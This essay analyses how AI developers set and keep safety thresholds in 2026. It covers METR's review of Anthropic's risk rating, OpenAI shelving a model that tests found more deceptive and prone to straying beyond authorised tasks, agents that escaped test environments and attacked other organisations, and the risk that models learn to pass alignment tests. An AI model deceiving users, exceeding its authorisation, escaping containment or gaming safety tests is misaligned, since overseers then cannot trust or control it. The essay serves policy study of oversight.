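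METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's policy describes this threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the pace before AI assistance. Nobody can observe how fast the company would now be moving without AI, so the speedup has to be estimated, and Anthropic's own estimate determines whether the threshold counts as crossed. On the same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

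Some critics think better access is not enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses these ties. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks cannot dismiss their supervisors.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that another obstacle is that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify. Cotra, who helped produce METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluators. This would help with ratings such as "low", which an outsider cannot refute in the way they could refute a claim that monitors catch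 nine in ten planted acts of sabotage.

### When safety depends on limited capability

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more for deployment controls than the agreement does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a 1% chance that it can carry out a serious plan, and a 50% chance that monitors would miss the attempt. If these chances are independent, the overall risk is 0.05%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to carry out the plan, the risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5%, even though the other two chances are unchanged.

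Safety that depends on models' limited ability to evade oversight weakens as models improve. The period covered by Anthropic's rating ended in mid-July. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of software tasks that models can complete would have doubled between mid-July and early November. Task length is only a rough guide to a model's ability to evade oversight, but Anthropic warns that the relevant abilities could change suddenly.

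A developer can still relax a control because a model is too weak to abuse the freedom, but the permission should cover only that model. The developer should test the ability again before extending the permission to a successor. Otherwise it might remove a monitor because one model could not get around the sandbox, then run a later model that can, still without the monitor.

Relaxing a control can also give a model an ability it lacked. A model that cannot carry out a long plan within one session may manage it with memory, more tools and hours of uninterrupted running time. Capability tests therefore have to use the conditions that will apply after the change. Even then, as Barnett and Thiergart argued, a failed attempt does not establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Evidence that a model is weak is thus a better reason to consider existing controls adequate than to remove them.

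### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's conduct in the summer and autumn of 2026 is the best evidence that a developer can hold to its own safety threshold. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment training. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, held back its larger training runs for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August.

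eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules while its largest planned run was idle. The new requirements were stricter and delayed the company's own work, which makes the change less suspect than most threshold revisions made during a crisis. OpenAI says the resulting safeguards for GPT-6 Astra include an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start to use it.

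The company then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) confirms that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

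OpenAI held to this threshold by giving up a planned product in a competitive market. It acted on the model's behavior in tests, without waiting for the model to harm customers. This counts against the view that commercial pressure always overrides safety thresholds.

The case is weaker evidence about how OpenAI will act next time. Outsiders don't know the pass mark, how far the model missed it, or whether a senior executive could have overruled the result. OpenAI also had a successor nearly ready, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in mid-November, so the delay lasted weeks. Holding to the same threshold would be harder if the company had no replacement and a rival had just released a better model. Outsiders are also more likely to hear that a company cancelled a release than that it waived a requirement.

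Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an unsafe model passes the alignment tests. Suppose each unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If a developer submits three such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 27%. The risk is greater if training teaches a model what the tests measure. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether companies' models have merely learned to do well on alignment benchmarks. There is no public evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra passed in this way. A developer can guard against the problem by keeping some tests away from the people who train the next candidate.

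### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give sufficient assurance about risk. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 with version 3 of the policy. It now publishes risk reports and a roadmap for its safety work.

Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. It also fits the strategy he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that careful development is possible. He argues that the strategy works far better if the company is at the frontier. On that reasoning, a company that stops alone loses influence while its rivals continue, and the world may be no safer. Amodei also lists decisions he says cost Anthropic money, including support for California's AI safety law and strict filters against biological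 misuse.

This is a serious argument, because rivals' behaviour affects how much good a pause would do. It would justify a conditional promise, such as one to stop if two named competitors also stop, but it is a weaker reason for having no firm promise at all.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and writes that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The problem goes beyond good faith, because a commitment to pause matters only when the company would rather continue. If the company can withdraw the commitment at that point, outsiders learn little from it about what the company will do.

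In mid-August, OpenAI paused while Anthropic, no longer bound by its earlier commitment, insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to carry on. By late September, both companies had reported slowing some training to improve safety, according to Cotra. Anthropic therefore did part of what its old policy might have required, but it chose when and how much to slow down, and nobody could have held it to more.

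After the change, Anthropic had no standing promise to pause if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. The August increase in the risk rating from "very low" to "low" therefore informed Anthropic's decision but did not settle it.

### Enforcement by the European Commission

A regulator can decide on a release without profiting from it, and can apply the same rule to every competitor. This partly answers Amodei's argument, because a company that stops under a common rule does not lose its customers to a rival that ignores the rule. Cotra, too, thinks that reducing the risk of losing control of AI will probably require shared standards that are enforced uniformly, including across borders.

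Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The threat of exclusion from the EU market is a stronger deterrent than a fine, provided the company believes the Commission would use it. A hypothetical company with annual sales of €40 billion, a quarter of them in the EU, would face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. If it saw a one-in-four chance of paying that much, the expected cost would be €300 million, and an early release that brought in more profit than this would still be profitable overall. Exclusion would cost the company about €830 million in sales every month.

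The first cases may come soon. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that left their test environments and attacked other organisations. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December the Commission had opened neither. A spokesperson said it had only asked for information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU, and was assessing the replies.

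Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, October 2026; Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, October 2026). The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Under a broad reading of the exemption, a developer answers to the Commission only for models it has put on the market, however dangerous its experiments are.

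The opposing argument is that the incidents show a failure to assess risk, even if the failure happened during internal research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that it could take this view. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies can reply that they meant their tests to be isolated, and the Commission can answer that the organisations attacked were real, but no court has settled the point.

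Whether the exemption covers internal use matters because developers usually loosen controls for their own staff first. If it does, the Commission can act only after a developer has extended the looser controls to customers. Calvin makes a related complaint that the separate document Anthropic wrote to meet legal requirements has no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI (2026) has a similar document, its Frontier Governance Framework, for European and Californian rules. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes internal practices that go beyond the law. A company remains free to change such practices because a regulator can hold it only to what the law requires.

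Enforcement is also slow. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, the Commission asked for information in October, and formal proceedings had not begun by early December. At METR's estimated pace, the length of task that models can complete would have more than doubled in that time. At this speed, the Commission can punish past failures and discourage future ones, but it cannot restore an approval prompt the day after an incident, so the developer still has to do that.

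### Who sets, checks and applies the limits

| Case | Who sets the limit | Who checks it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misalignment rating | Anthropic | Anthropic, then METR with limited access | Anthropic raised the rating, with no promise to pause |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic withdrew the commitment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI shelved the model |
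| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers | The European Commission | The Commission asked for information and may investigate |

Of these, only OpenAI's internal rule stopped a release, and no outsider is known to have checked it. So a developer's self-interest doesn't make its threshold worthless, but outsiders can't tell whether the developer would keep to it if doing so became inconvenient. A developer could help by publishing each threshold before testing, then reporting every time a model failed, including when managers let it proceed.

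The companies also handled uncertainty differently. OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic's "low" was a best estimate, and METR could agree with it while finding the evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment. A developer can therefore follow its threshold and still relax a control on weak evidence, if the threshold requires only a best estimate. For irreversible harm, a rule like OpenAI's gives more protection because uncertainty delays relaxing the controls.

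A developer can also breach a safety threshold without anyone deciding to. Anthropic had introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. The Next Web reported that the filters did not run on 133 million conversations with Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The requirement remained in force throughout. A daily check that the filters blocked a harmless test message sent through the contractors' system could have exposed the gap within a day.
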